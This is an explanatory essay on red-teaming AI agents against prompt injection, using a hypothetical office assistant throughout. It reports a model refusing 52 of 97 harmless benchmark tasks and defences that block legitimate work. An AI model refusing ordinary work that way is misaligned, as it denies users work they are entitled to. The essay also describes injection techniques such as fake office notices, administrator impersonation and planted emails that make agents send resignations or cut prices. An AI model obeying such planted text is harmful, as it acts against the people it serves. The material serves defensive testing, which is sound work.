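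*From Firewalls to Frontiers* recommends recording an AI weakness that has no patch as a class, and each way of exploiting it as a separate vulnerability. Software security already does this. The Common Weakness Enumeration lists SQL injection as a class, while a separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, lists individual flaws in particular products. For the office assistant, the class is that the model may act on instructions from strangers, and the supplier's email is one instance. Retraining the model on that email may stop that attack but leave the model open to others in the same class. The parameterised query, by contrast, blocked the whole class of SQL injection, at least for that search box.

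### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Published defences often look much stronger than they are because their developers test them against a fixed list of known attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. For each defence, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues chose the attack they thought most likely to work. Their automated attacks generated candidate prompts, scored them against the defended system and used the scores to produce better candidates. They also held a competition with over 500 human participants. Adaptive attacks of this kind had broken many defences for image classifiers years earlier.

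| Type of defence | Defence | Success of automated attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Over 95% |
| | RPO | 98% |
| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ | 100% |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Filters | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Over 90% |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew its design |

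Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, and Spotlighting marks which text the model should trust. The attack success rate against each had been as low as 1 per cent for the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The success rate against MetaSecAlign had been 2 per cent there.

One injection that got past a filter looked like an ordinary office notice. It said company policy required staff to log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a temporary file. A filter strict enough to block this notice would probably also block many genuine ones.

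These percentages do not predict how often a typical criminal would succeed. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks a lot of computing power, and in the filter tests the attacker could see the filter's confidence score, which a stranger sending an email could not see. They were testing whether each defence could be broken at all, not how hard it would be. They still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

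On a selected set of scenarios and defences, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent of cases and the human participants succeeded in all of them. A scenario counted as a human success if any participant broke it.

Other adaptive tests have found smaller gaps. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences for a small model, Qwen3-4B. The average success rate was 21.7 per cent for the fixed attacks and 41.8 per cent for the adaptive ones, so the fixed attacks revealed about half of the measured risk.

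### Fixes that block ordinary work

A fix can also stop the assistant from doing its job. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 a set of 97 harmless tasks from a version of AgentDojo, with no planted instructions. The model refused 52. The researchers suspect that it associated the well-known benchmark with attacks, so it might refuse far less often in a real office.

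If a test contains only attacks, every such refusal counts as a success. An office assistant that ignored all requests in emails would pass because it would never leak the price list, even though it would also fail to answer the supplier. The retest should therefore include ordinary tasks, especially ones where the assistant should follow a request from someone other than the employee.

*AgentDyn* (2026) is a benchmark with many tasks of this kind. Some defences that had near-zero attack success rates on AgentDojo did not stop AgentDyn's attacks, and most of the others blocked too much legitimate work.

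### What can change while the owner does nothing

The company itself makes most of the changes that could invalidate a clean test of the help page. For the assistant, at least five things can change without any action by the company:

- The provider can update or replace the model.
- Retrieved documents change whenever someone sends an email or edits a file.
- Memory grows with use, and a planted instruction can enter it weeks before it has any effect.
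- The supplier of a connected tool can rewrite the tool's description or change what it returns.
- Attackers learn new methods and get better models to help them.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a documented case of the first kind of change. In October 2024, Anthropic released an upgraded version under the same name. According to CAISI, the upgraded model was significantly more robust than its predecessor against attacks from earlier tests. This improvement made the old measurements inaccurate for the new version. A test report that gave only the model's name would not have shown which version the results described.

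CAISI then ran a red-teaming exercise with the UK AI Security Institute to develop attacks for the upgraded model. The red teamers developed the attacks on some of AgentDojo's office tasks and tested them on others. The strongest older attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time, and the strongest new one 81 per cent. The new attacks also worked in the banking, travel and messaging environments, which suggests that an attacker may not need to know much about the target. A company that had only rerun its old attacks after the update would have seen the improvement without learning that the model was still vulnerable to new ones.

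OpenAI's models also respond differently to the same attacks from one version to the next. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) replayed a stored set of attacks against several GPT-5 versions and found that some earlier versions failed up to nearly twice as often as later ones. In a separate experiment, attacks tailored to one model did not always work on others. If a stored attack stops working after an update, the new model may be safer, or it may still be vulnerable to a different attack.

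### Stronger defences and stronger attackers in 2026

OpenAI responded to the problem of fixed attack sets with GPT-Red, a model that attacks other models and was trained alongside them. GPT-Red earned a reward for each valid, successful attack, and the defending models earned rewards for resisting the attack and completing their original task. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new methods, which gave the defenders harder examples to learn from. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6.

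GPT-5.6's resistance depended heavily on how familiar the attacks were. It resisted all the human-written attacks from Gray Swan's competition; one apparent success turned out to be a scoring error. When GPT-Red wrote new attacks for the same scenarios, fewer than 4 per cent succeeded. But GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50 to 89 per cent on difficult attacks, datasets and a whole area of work that OpenAI had kept out of training. Wallace and colleagues write that robustness "remains far from solved".

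Better attackers can make a result obsolete even if the target stays exactly the same. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, a November report from Google DeepMind, had teams of AI agents attack several models in 100 scenarios. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each target withstood 150 attempts:

| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
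|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79 | 82 | 70 | 31 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76 | 77 | 73 | 34 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100 | 100 | 100 | 87 |

A tester with only the three weaker attackers would have reported that Gemini 4 Argon withstood every attack. When the attackers used Gemini 4 Argon themselves, they succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 attempts and in 34 within the full 320.

These rates probably overstate the danger to the price list. The attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, such as recording a blood pressure reading while the user was booking a tutor. Kurakin and colleagues chose harmless goals to measure whether a model ignores planted instructions, separately from whether it recognises harm. A model that records the reading might still refuse to send a confidential file. The tests also left out the protections that Google adds around its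 models.

An attack can also fail because the test is flawed. *RAISED* (2026) tested its training-based defence against an automated adaptive attack. In most set-ups the attack never succeeded, so it had nothing to learn from, and the paper does not report these runs as evidence of robustness.

### Flaws that software cannot patch either

*From Firewalls to Frontiers* points out that ordinary software also has weaknesses that no general patch can fix. Spectre is a class of flaws in modern processors that can let one program work out another's secrets. The Border Gateway Protocol (BGP), which networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, is insecure by design but too widely used to replace. In both cases, the industry patches particular exploits where it can, adds safeguards that make attacks harder, and relies on several layers of defence. A company can treat prompt injection the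 same way.

The parallel is a good guide to how to respond, but the two situations are not equal. Spectre and BGP are exceptions in a field where most findings lead to a repair, whereas prompt injection affects nearly every agent that reads text from strangers. Clean results for ordinary software also go out of date as new methods of attack appear, but with a model the attacker may only need new wording.

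*From Firewalls to Frontiers* also mentions a hopeful difference. The internet already depends on BGP, but companies are still deciding how to build AI systems and can choose safer designs from the start.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) argues that the history of SQL injection points to such a design. Programmers solved SQL injection with parameterised queries, which keep commands separate from data, rather than by getting better at recognising malicious search terms. A language model cannot separate instructions from data in this way, so the paper concludes that software outside the model has to do it.

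### Limiting what the agent may do

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, puts this idea into practice. It divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program step by step. In the office assistant, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the employee's request but none of the mail. It writes a short program: fetch the new messages, find the order number in each, look up the purchase order, and reply to the sender with the delivery date.
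2. The interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from an email, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, such as an order number.
4. The interpreter labels each value. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, the label records where the value came from and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the company's security policy and blocks the call if it breaks a rule.

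The hidden passage in the supplier's email can no longer add a search for the price list, because the planning model wrote the program without seeing the email. The attacker could still get the quarantined model to return "price list" in place of the order number. The planned search would then fetch the price list, and the planned reply would send it to the supplier, who is the attacker. If the price list's label allows only employees to read it, the interpreter applies the security policy and blocks the message.

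Somebody therefore has to write a policy that protects the price list but lets a supplier learn the delivery date from its own purchase order. Writing such policies can be a lot of work. *AutoDojo* (2026), another benchmark, left CaMeL out of one comparison because CaMeL needed extensive policies for each set of tasks.

CaMeL also makes agents less useful. Narisetty and colleagues cite a test on AgentDojo in which an agent with CaMeL completed 77 per cent of tasks, compared with 84 per cent for an unprotected one, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL reduced the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to choose the steps before the agent read the data. For example, if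 the delivery date is in a second file mentioned in the purchase order, the agent cannot add a step to open that file.

In the worst case, a defense makes the system it protects useless. *AutoDojo* reports that CaMeL had an attack success rate of zero on AgentDyn's tasks but also completed none of them.

Because CaMeL restricts only actions, a planted instruction can still make the quarantined model write a misleading summary, such as one that leaves out an urgent deadline. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a request, CaMeL also treats that text as a trusted instruction. Tasks such as "add any meeting requests to my calendar" are hard to secure too, because the email has to influence what the agent does. Designs like CaMeL can ask the user to approve such actions, but people who get many approval requests tend to stop reading them carefully.

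### Testing the boundary in the old way

A penetration tester could examine the interpreter in much the same way as the help page. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* advises assuming that a model will produce arbitrary output if it receives untrusted input. The tester can apply this advice by replacing the quarantined model with a small program that always returns "price list", then checking whether the interpreter blocks the reply. The interpreter should behave the same way every time given the same plan and labels, so the tester does not need 600 runs. If the reply gets through, the cause is in the code or the policy, where someone can fix it.

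Peters-Gill and colleagues found and repaired a flaw of this kind. They built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one coordinated the work and one sent messages. The first two agents handled an instruction planted in the database as harmless data. But the coordinating agent's program pasted it into the request for the messaging agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as trusted. The messaging agent then emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

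The repair gives agents one channel for instructions and another for data, and the interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it with 949 attack cases on each of five models. The average attack success rate was 12.9 per cent without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL on each agent separately, and zero after the repair. Every attack that got past the separately protected agents exploited the same flaw, so the repair blocked a class of attacks, much as the parameterised query did.

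The fact that no attacks succeeded is weak evidence by itself, since GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in this set even without CaMeL. The argument for why the repair works is stronger evidence, and anyone can check it against the code. Other researchers making such checks found that CaMeL's interpreter can lose track of a value's origin when the value depends on an untrusted condition. The repaired version still has this flaw, which is an ordinary programming problem that developers can fix.

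Narisetty and colleagues warn that most designs of this type have been tested only against fixed attacks, the same method that made earlier defences look strong. They therefore ran an adaptive attack against Progent, which checks each of an agent's tool calls against a set of rules. Progent reduced the success rate of a standard attack from 25.8 to 4.2 per cent, and the adaptive attack succeeded no more often, at 2.6 per cent. The share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2 to 27.1 per cent. The evidence is limited because the test used one small model and one handwritten attack, and the researchers' company builds security tools on the same principle.

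*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested a simpler boundary, which also held. An AI attacker tried to extract secrets from nine systems with different defences in more than 20,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, but when ordinary application code checked the output, no secrets leaked in 15,000 attacks. This kind of check works best for secrets with a fixed form, such as passwords. A check that recognised every paraphrase of a price list would be harder to write.

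### Break-fix cycles and the attacker's costs

Many companies will want agents that can do more than a strict boundary allows, so they will have to accept some risk and try to reduce it. Microsoft's red team recommends break-fix cycles, which Microsoft used on its Phi-3 language models. Testers attack a system, developers add mitigations, and the two steps repeat until the system withstands a wide range of attacks. A mitigation can introduce new risks, so each round has to test the latest fixes as well as the original weaknesses.

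The aim of these cycles is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. Suppose each attempt costs an attacker £1 in effort and risk, and a competitor would pay £1,000 for the price list. If an email works 0.5 per cent of the time, a leak takes 200 attempts on average and costs £200, so the attack is profitable. If the company cuts the rate to 0.05 per cent, a leak takes 2,000 attempts and costs £2,000. The assistant still has the weakness, but an attacker who wants money has little reason to exploit it.

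That calculation can go out of date too. The attackers in Kurakin and colleagues' experiment needed fewer attempts once they had a better model, and a new model might also make each attempt cheaper. The company therefore has to repeat its tests to know whether an attack would still lose the attacker money.

Microsoft's red team expects prompt injection to follow the same course as buffer overflows, in which excess input overwrites neighbouring memory. Buffer overflows were a major problem in the early 2000s and still exist, but safer design and layered defences now largely contain them. Narisetty and colleagues attribute that success to structural changes, such as checking the length of inputs and preventing computers from running data as code. If they are right, the comparison supports limiting what agents may do at least as much as it supports further retraining.

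## How continuous and runtime red teaming is carried out

Continuous and runtime AI red teaming are often described together, but a company can do either without the other. Continuous red teaming means running tests on a schedule and whenever the system changes, and comparing results over time. Runtime red teaming tests the assembled system as it operates with its tools, data and permissions, in production or in a faithful copy.

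| | Once | Repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | A developer sends 500 jailbreak prompts to a new model before release | The developer resends the prompts to every later version |
| Assembled system | Testers attack the office assistant for two weeks before its launch | Testers attack a copy of the assistant every month and after each change |

Monitoring and filtering also happen while a system operates, but they are not red teaming because neither one attacks the system. A monitor tracks what the assistant does with real emails and raises an alert when something looks wrong. A filter blocks text or actions that it classifies as dangerous. If the monitor raises no alerts for a month, the assistant may have resisted every attack, the monitor may have missed some, or nobody may have attacked it. A red team can find out how often the monitor misses attacks by sending its own and counting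 how many raise alerts.

Vendors' vocabulary can hide the difference between testing a system and defending it. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists a supplier that offers one product for continuous testing and another for "runtime protection". The second is a defence, which a red team would test. Monitoring can still supply material for attacks. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company's own tests imitate techniques that outsiders have used against its products.

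### One cycle on the office assistant

Suppose the company wants to give the assistant a calendar tool for reading invitations and booking meetings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) outlines a red-team process that starts with a threat model, moves to automated and human attacks, and ends with a stored set of regression tests. A full cycle for the assistant could have nine steps, each of which can go wrong.

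1. A trigger starts the cycle. Here it is the new tool, but it could also be a date in the schedule or a new model version. The company can miss a trigger, because the provider may update the model, or a supplier may rewrite a tool description, without announcing it. Running a few stored attacks every day would catch some of these silent changes.

2. The testers choose goals, starting from possible harms. Anyone can send an employee an invitation, so strangers now have another way to get text into the context. The testers pick two goals: to make the assistant attach the price list to a meeting with outside guests, and to make it cancel a genuine meeting. Harms that nobody thinks of at this stage will probably go untested.

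3. People and an attacking model write the attacks. The threat model lets them fill in the title and description of one invitation, which is all an outsider could do. An attacking model may "succeed" by changing something that a real attacker could not reach. To prevent this, Wallace and colleagues used programs and other models to reject invalid attacks by GPT-Red, OpenAI's attacking model. Attackers also need a chance to revise. In tests on customer-management tasks, *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) reports that its attacker's success rate rose from about 37 per cent in the first round to over 85 per cent within three.

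4. The testers run the attacks in a copy of the assistant. It has the same model version, system prompt, tools and permissions as the original, plus a fake price list with product codes that appear nowhere else. Each run starts with a fresh mailbox and calendar, and a block stops messages to real people. The copy can fall out of date. If an administrator widens the real assistant's permissions and nobody updates the copy, the results will describe a system that no longer exists.

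5. A judge decides which attacks succeeded. A simple program can search outgoing messages and calendar entries for the made-up codes. It would miss a message that gave the prices without the codes, so a language model also reads the output, and it can make mistakes of its own.

6. People review the flagged runs and a sample of the rest. They remove false alarms and rate the severity of each real failure. An automated attacker can easily produce more flagged runs than they have time to read.

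7. Developers repair what they can. They might stop the assistant from attaching any file to a meeting with outside guests, which closes that route whatever the model generates. The retest includes harmless invitations as well as attacks, in case the repair interferes with ordinary work.

8. The testers add successful attacks to the regression set. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends sorting them first and turning a subset into reproducible tests. The testers save the mailbox, files and settings along with each invitation.

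9. A manager decides whether to release the new version. If the company has not agreed on a threshold before seeing the results, an approaching deadline can make almost any result look acceptable.

### Regression sets and release thresholds

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* says that every new version must pass the full regression set before release. This rule suits the help page, where a repaired search box should resist the saved request every time. Applied literally, it would block most releases of the assistant. Suppose the set contains 200 attacks and each still works 1 per cent of the time. If the testers run each attack once, the probability that none succeeds is 0.99^200, or about 13 per cent. A new version exactly as safe as the old one would therefore fail about 87 per cent of the time.

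*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes judging an agent by its rate of success or failure and giving a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. If the company will accept a leak in at most 2 per cent of attacks, a version passes when the whole confidence interval for its leak rate is below that limit and fails when the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

| Leaks | Estimated rate | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
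|---|---|---|---|
| 3 in 600 runs | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.5% | Pass |
| 1 in 100 runs | 1% | 0.03% to 5.4% | Inconclusive |
| 8 in 100 runs | 8% | 3.5% to 15% | Fail |

If the verdict is inconclusive, the testers need more runs. The limit should depend on the harm. A 2 per cent limit might be reasonable for a wrongly booked meeting, but at that rate an attacker could get the price list in about 50 tries on average. For the most serious harms, the company can require a barrier in ordinary software, which testers can check with a pass-or-fail test.

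A stored attack becomes less useful if the assistant has only learned to resist its exact wording. *Agent Hacks Agents* (2026) describes an automated attacker that also records why an attack succeeded, for example that several edits can each be harmless but together remove a security control. With these records, its success rate on unseen scenarios was 14.2 percentage points higher than the strongest competing method's. Testers can use such records to write new attacks of the same type in each cycle.

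Regression sets grow, and it is hard to know which tests to skip. In ordinary software, developers can often rerun only the tests that a code change could affect. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of one organisation's agent, notes that a change to an agent does not directly identify the affected test questions. The study instead estimates the full score from past results and a partial new run. This could reduce the testing needed to track an average score over time, but the study did not measure whether the method catches regressions or leads to the right release decisions.

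### Detecting a change between two rounds

Suppose an update to the model doubles the average attack success rate from 1 to 2 per cent. To decide whether a difference between two rounds is more than chance, testers can calculate

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p(1 − p) / n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the success rates in the two rounds, p is their average, and n is the number of runs in each round. If the underlying success rate had not changed, z would fall outside ±1.96 in about 5 per cent of comparisons.

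| Test in each round | Runs | Expected successes | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 scenarios, one run each | 200 | 2, then 4 | 0.8 |
| 200 scenarios, 20 runs each | 4,000 | 40, then 80 | 3.7 |

With one run per scenario, the doubling would look like ordinary variation. With 20 it seems unmistakable, but that result comes from treating all 4,000 runs as independent. They aren't, because an attack that fails in its first few runs will probably fail in most of the others. If each attack either always works or never does, 20 runs provide no more information than one.

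The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this effect. It is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between scenarios, as opposed to differences between runs of the same scenario. With m runs of each scenario, the test is worth only this many independent runs:

effective runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, found correlations of 0.30 to 0.77 on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tools. With ρ = 0.3 and 20 runs per scenario, the divisor is 6.7, so 4,000 runs give about as much information as 600 independent ones. z then falls from 3.7 to 1.4, and the doubling is no longer clearly distinguishable from chance. GAIA measures ability, not resistance to attack, so the assistant's correlation could be higher or lower.

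Ignoring this effect makes results look too precise. In the example, the true standard error, which measures the uncertainty of an estimate, is 2.6 times the simple one. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluation results, notes that the true standard error can be more than three times the simple one.

The best remedy is to use more scenarios. If the testers spread the same 4,000 runs over 1,000 scenarios, with four runs each, the test gives about as much information as 2,100 independent runs, and z is about 2.7. Mustahsan and colleagues also recommend adding scenarios before adding runs. Adding scenarios requires people or attacking models to write many more realistic attacks, whereas repeating an old attack takes only computing time.

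The correction is too strict if both rounds use the same 200 scenarios and the company only wants to know whether the results for those scenarios have changed. The testers can then compare each scenario with itself, so differences in difficulty largely cancel out. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for these paired comparisons. But a clear change on the stored scenarios may be weak evidence about other attacks. All 40 extra successes could come from two scenarios in which the attack went from never working to working 20 times out of 20. The testers could be confident that the assistant had become vulnerable to those two attacks, but not that attacks in general had become twice as successful.

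Testers can check the comparison method before relying on it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference the method finds is a false alarm. The earlier method the paper adapts, published by Kaplan the same year, also used positive controls, which are known changes that a method should detect. For the office assistant, the testers could switch off a safeguard in the copy and see whether the measured success rate rises.

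### Tests in production

A copy can never match the real assistant exactly, so a company may also want to attack the version its employees use. It could create a test account with a purchasing employee's permissions but invented emails and files. The attack emails would come from an address the company controls, and the account could send messages only to addresses on a short list. The company could limit the damage from mistakes by capping attempts per hour and having a way to stop the test immediately.

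The model's provider and the tools' suppliers should agree to the test in advance, as the owners of outside computers do before a penetration test. Any employees whose calendars or files the assistant might reach should also agree. At least one manager must be able to tell the test from a real attack, even if the company also wants to know whether its security staff notice. The test's limits must apply to the assistant as well as the testers, because agents have harmed outsiders during tests.

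If the testers plant an instruction in a file that everyone at the company can search, another employee's assistant may retrieve and follow it. The testers therefore need to keep planted files away from real users and remove every trace afterwards, including anything the assistant has saved to memory. The restrictions also make the test less realistic, because an account that can write to only three addresses may not reveal everything an attacker could do.

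In 2026, OpenAI tested a live agent, built by Andon Labs, that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent talked to customers, set prices and ordered stock. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the agent and a close simulation to practise on. GPT-Red then attacked the live agent and achieved all three of its goals. It got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order an item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. Its attack included false information that made the message seem to come from a trusted administrator.

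OpenAI reported the weaknesses, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the result. The order of work is a good model for other companies because most of the failed attempts took place in the simulation. In a company's own test, the "other customer" should be a second test account.

### OpenAI's trained attackers

*A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes the usual arrangement for automated red teaming, in which an attack model writes prompts, the target responds, and a judge model decides whether the response is unsafe. Some systems also learn during the test. The framework in *CART* (2026), for example, uses earlier results to guide later attacks.

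OpenAI built a system of this kind for ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that can click and type on the user's behalf. The company described it in December 2025:

1. The attack model drafts a prompt injection, such as an email for the user's inbox.
2. A simulator runs the browser agent on the draft and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attack model revises the draft and tries again, several times if necessary, before submitting a final version.
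4. OpenAI trains a new version of the agent to resist the successful attacks, and uses the records to improve monitoring and other safeguards.

The attack model was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards success. It also had an advantage over outsiders because it could see the agent's full reasoning. In one of its attacks, a planted email contained instructions for the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent found the email and sent the resignation instead.

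According to OpenAI, the attack model found strategies that had not appeared in its human red teaming or in outside reports, and some attacks unfolded over tens or hundreds of steps. By the time of the announcement, every Atlas user had a newly trained agent. OpenAI published no attack success rates from before or after the update, so readers cannot tell from its account how much safer Atlas became.

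In scenarios from Gray Swan's competition, GPT-Red, OpenAI's more general attacker from July 2026, succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for human red teamers. Part of the difference came from being able to practise on the target. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as people when it had to write a single attack and much better when it could test its drafts first.

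Repeated testing and training can make a known kind of attack much less effective. An early version of GPT-Red produced attacks that imitated the target model's own reasoning, so that the target treated the attacker's plan as its own. These attacks worked more than 95 per cent of the time on GPT-5.1 and less than 10 per cent on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Srivastava and colleagues suggest that older models often make better attackers because newer ones tend to refuse to write harmful prompts. That may be true of ordinary commercial models, but a developer can avoid the problem by training a model specifically to attack. Both GPT-Red and Google DeepMind's tests with Gemini 4 Argon suggest that more capable attackers find more weaknesses.

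### Dreadnode's three-hour test

Companies without OpenAI's resources can buy or download automated attackers. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) describe an agent built by their security company, Dreadnode. An operator states the goals in ordinary language, and the agent chooses the methods, runs the attacks and scores the results.

In their case study, the agent attacked Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in pursuit of 68 goals, such as obtaining ransomware or discriminatory text. It used three attack methods and four ways of disguising a request, and also tried undisguised requests. It carried out 674 attacks with 7,727 individual trials in about three hours, and the operator wrote no code.

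The paper reports an attack success rate of 85 per cent, which apparently includes 152 responses that the judge had classed as refusals. According to the paper's table, the judge classed 401 attacks (59.5 per cent) as full jailbreaks, 20 as partial successes and 253 as refusals. The 85 per cent corresponds to 573 "findings", which is 152 more than the full and partial successes combined, and exactly 152 findings had a low severity rating.

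The same model, Kimi K2, wrote the attacks and judged the responses, so any blind spots could have affected both. Dreadnode's software lets people correct the judge's verdicts and then recalculates the totals. But at two minutes each, reviewing all 573 findings would take about 19 hours, more than six times as long as the test.

The study shows that an agent can run many attacks quickly. It provides less support for the claim that the agent reduces weeks of work to hours, because Dheekonda and colleagues did not compare the agent with expert testers on the same task. The study was also not a runtime test, because Llama Scout had no tools, mailbox or permissions. A similar test of the office assistant's model would not show whether the price list could leave the company.

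### What PyRIT, garak and Promptfoo do

Three widely used open-source tools cover different parts of the cycle:

| Tool | Main use | Possible use for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| garak, from NVIDIA | Scans a model with prepared attacks and checks the responses | A first check when the provider offers a new model |
| PyRIT, from Microsoft | Lets testers program attacks, including long conversations and attacks with images or sound | A custom attack that adapts to the assistant's replies |
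| Promptfoo | Runs tests from a configuration file, often automatically when developers change the software | Rerunning the regression set before each release |

*AVISE* (Lempinen, Kemppainen and Raesalmi, 2026) summarises criticisms of these and similar tools, including that garak relies heavily on fixed attacks and has a high margin of error, and that PyRIT requires considerable skill in writing prompts. It also cites a study which found that most frameworks treat each test run as an isolated event, although testing variable systems requires combining results from many runs. Both garak and PyRIT have had new releases since the paper appeared in April 2026, so some of the details may be out of date.

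This software can send an attack and score the result, but the company still has to build a faithful copy of the assistant, including its mailbox, files and permissions. Agent Security Index recommends that companies choosing such software check whether it can attack the real application and deliver indirect injections through documents and tools.

In March, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would acquire Promptfoo and build its technology into Frontier, a platform for companies' AI agents. In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, founders Webster and D'Angelo promised to keep the tool open source and said that more than 350,000 developers had used it. Anyone can therefore inspect the code, but a company that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of other providers should know that OpenAI owns it.

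### Four objections and the missing comparison

Automated tools with a fixed catalogue of attacks can fairly be criticised for mostly repeating known patterns, and Dheekonda and colleagues acknowledge that no such catalogue can be complete. Trained attackers can have the same problem. When Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against a single target, it often settled on a narrow range of strategies, but training against many different targets produced more variety. The new strategies found in the Atlas programme are evidence that automation can go beyond known attacks, though Wallace and colleagues warn that people may still discover kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses. It makes sense to automate the repeated work and leave people time to look for new kinds of failure.

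A second problem is that developers may tune a system to the tests. Srivastava and colleagues warn of systems that pass known tests without becoming more robust in general. OpenAI tried to guard against this by training GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks and keeping the stronger half for evaluation. The company with the office assistant could withhold some of its regression set from the developers and replace part of it regularly.

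Results scored by a judge are especially hard to compare over time. If the company switches judges between rounds, the success rate may change even though the assistant has not. Testers can avoid this by having the new judge rescore the old responses. Even if the judge stays the same, a change in the assistant's writing style can affect its accuracy. Srivastava and colleagues cite a study in which style changes raised the share of harmful responses a judge missed, by up to 24 percentage points. Checks on actions, such as a search of the mail log, are much less prone to this problem.

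Cost is the hardest objection to answer in general because estimates differ widely. Bhardwaj calculates that if a complex agent run costs $5 to $15, running 50 scenarios 100 times each would cost $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj's own experiments used simpler tasks, and their 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, or about three cents each. At these prices, the 4,000-run test of the assistant could cost from about $120 to $60,000.

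Testers can save money by using the sequential probability ratio test, a standard method from the 1940s, to reassess the evidence after each run and stop once it strongly favours one conclusion. This reduced the number of runs by 78 per cent in Bhardwaj's experiments. Bhardwaj also proposes analysing records of past runs, which costs almost nothing, but testers cannot learn from old records how a new version would respond to an attack. A company might reasonably run a small sample of the tests every day and the full set only after a significant change.

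Companies would most like to know whether continuous red teaming prevents more incidents than an annual test, but Srivastava and colleagues' review of research from 2022 to 2025 contains no such comparison. The case for continuous testing therefore rests mainly on indirect evidence: models and data change, attackers improve, and old results no longer apply to the current system. These are good reasons to test more than once, but they do not show whether to test daily, monthly or quarterly. A company can gather some evidence itself by recording when each weakness first appeared and when a test found it. If most weaknesses appear soon after updates, testing after each update is probably more useful than a fixed monthly schedule.

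## Whether AI red teaming is a separate discipline

A company that wants to regularly test its office assistant could use the security testers who examined the help page or hire a separate AI red team. The choice depends partly on whether AI red teaming is a separate discipline, and researchers disagree about that.

*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, a 2025 position paper written mostly at Carnegie Mellon University, calls AI red teaming a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red teaming. It recommends adding AI experts to cyber red teams and security experts to AI red teams, and eventually merging the teams. CISA's Spring and Bawa argue more broadly that AI testing belongs within ordinary software testing. Other researchers want separate bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) for AI and separate centres to handle reports about it.

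### Three premises for a merger

The argument for merging the disciplines starts from the premise that attackers take the easiest route, whether it runs through a model or the software around it. A thief who wants the price list will use SQL injection if that is easier than writing a persuasive email. The phishing pages that Apruzzese and colleagues examined support this premise, since their creators stretched logos rather than calculating gradients. Somebody therefore has to compare all the routes into a system, but different people can test different routes. The premise also does not cover failures that involve no attacker.

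Another premise is that AI products consist mostly of software. This is true of the office assistant, whose web server, mail tool and file search are all conventional programs. However, the amount of code is a poor guide to where the risk lies. In the attack on the price list, all of that software worked as its developers intended, and the outcome depended on what the model generated. The premise shows that AI red teamers need software skills, but it does not show that software testers can manage without AI skills, and *From Firewalls to Frontiers* does not claim that they can.

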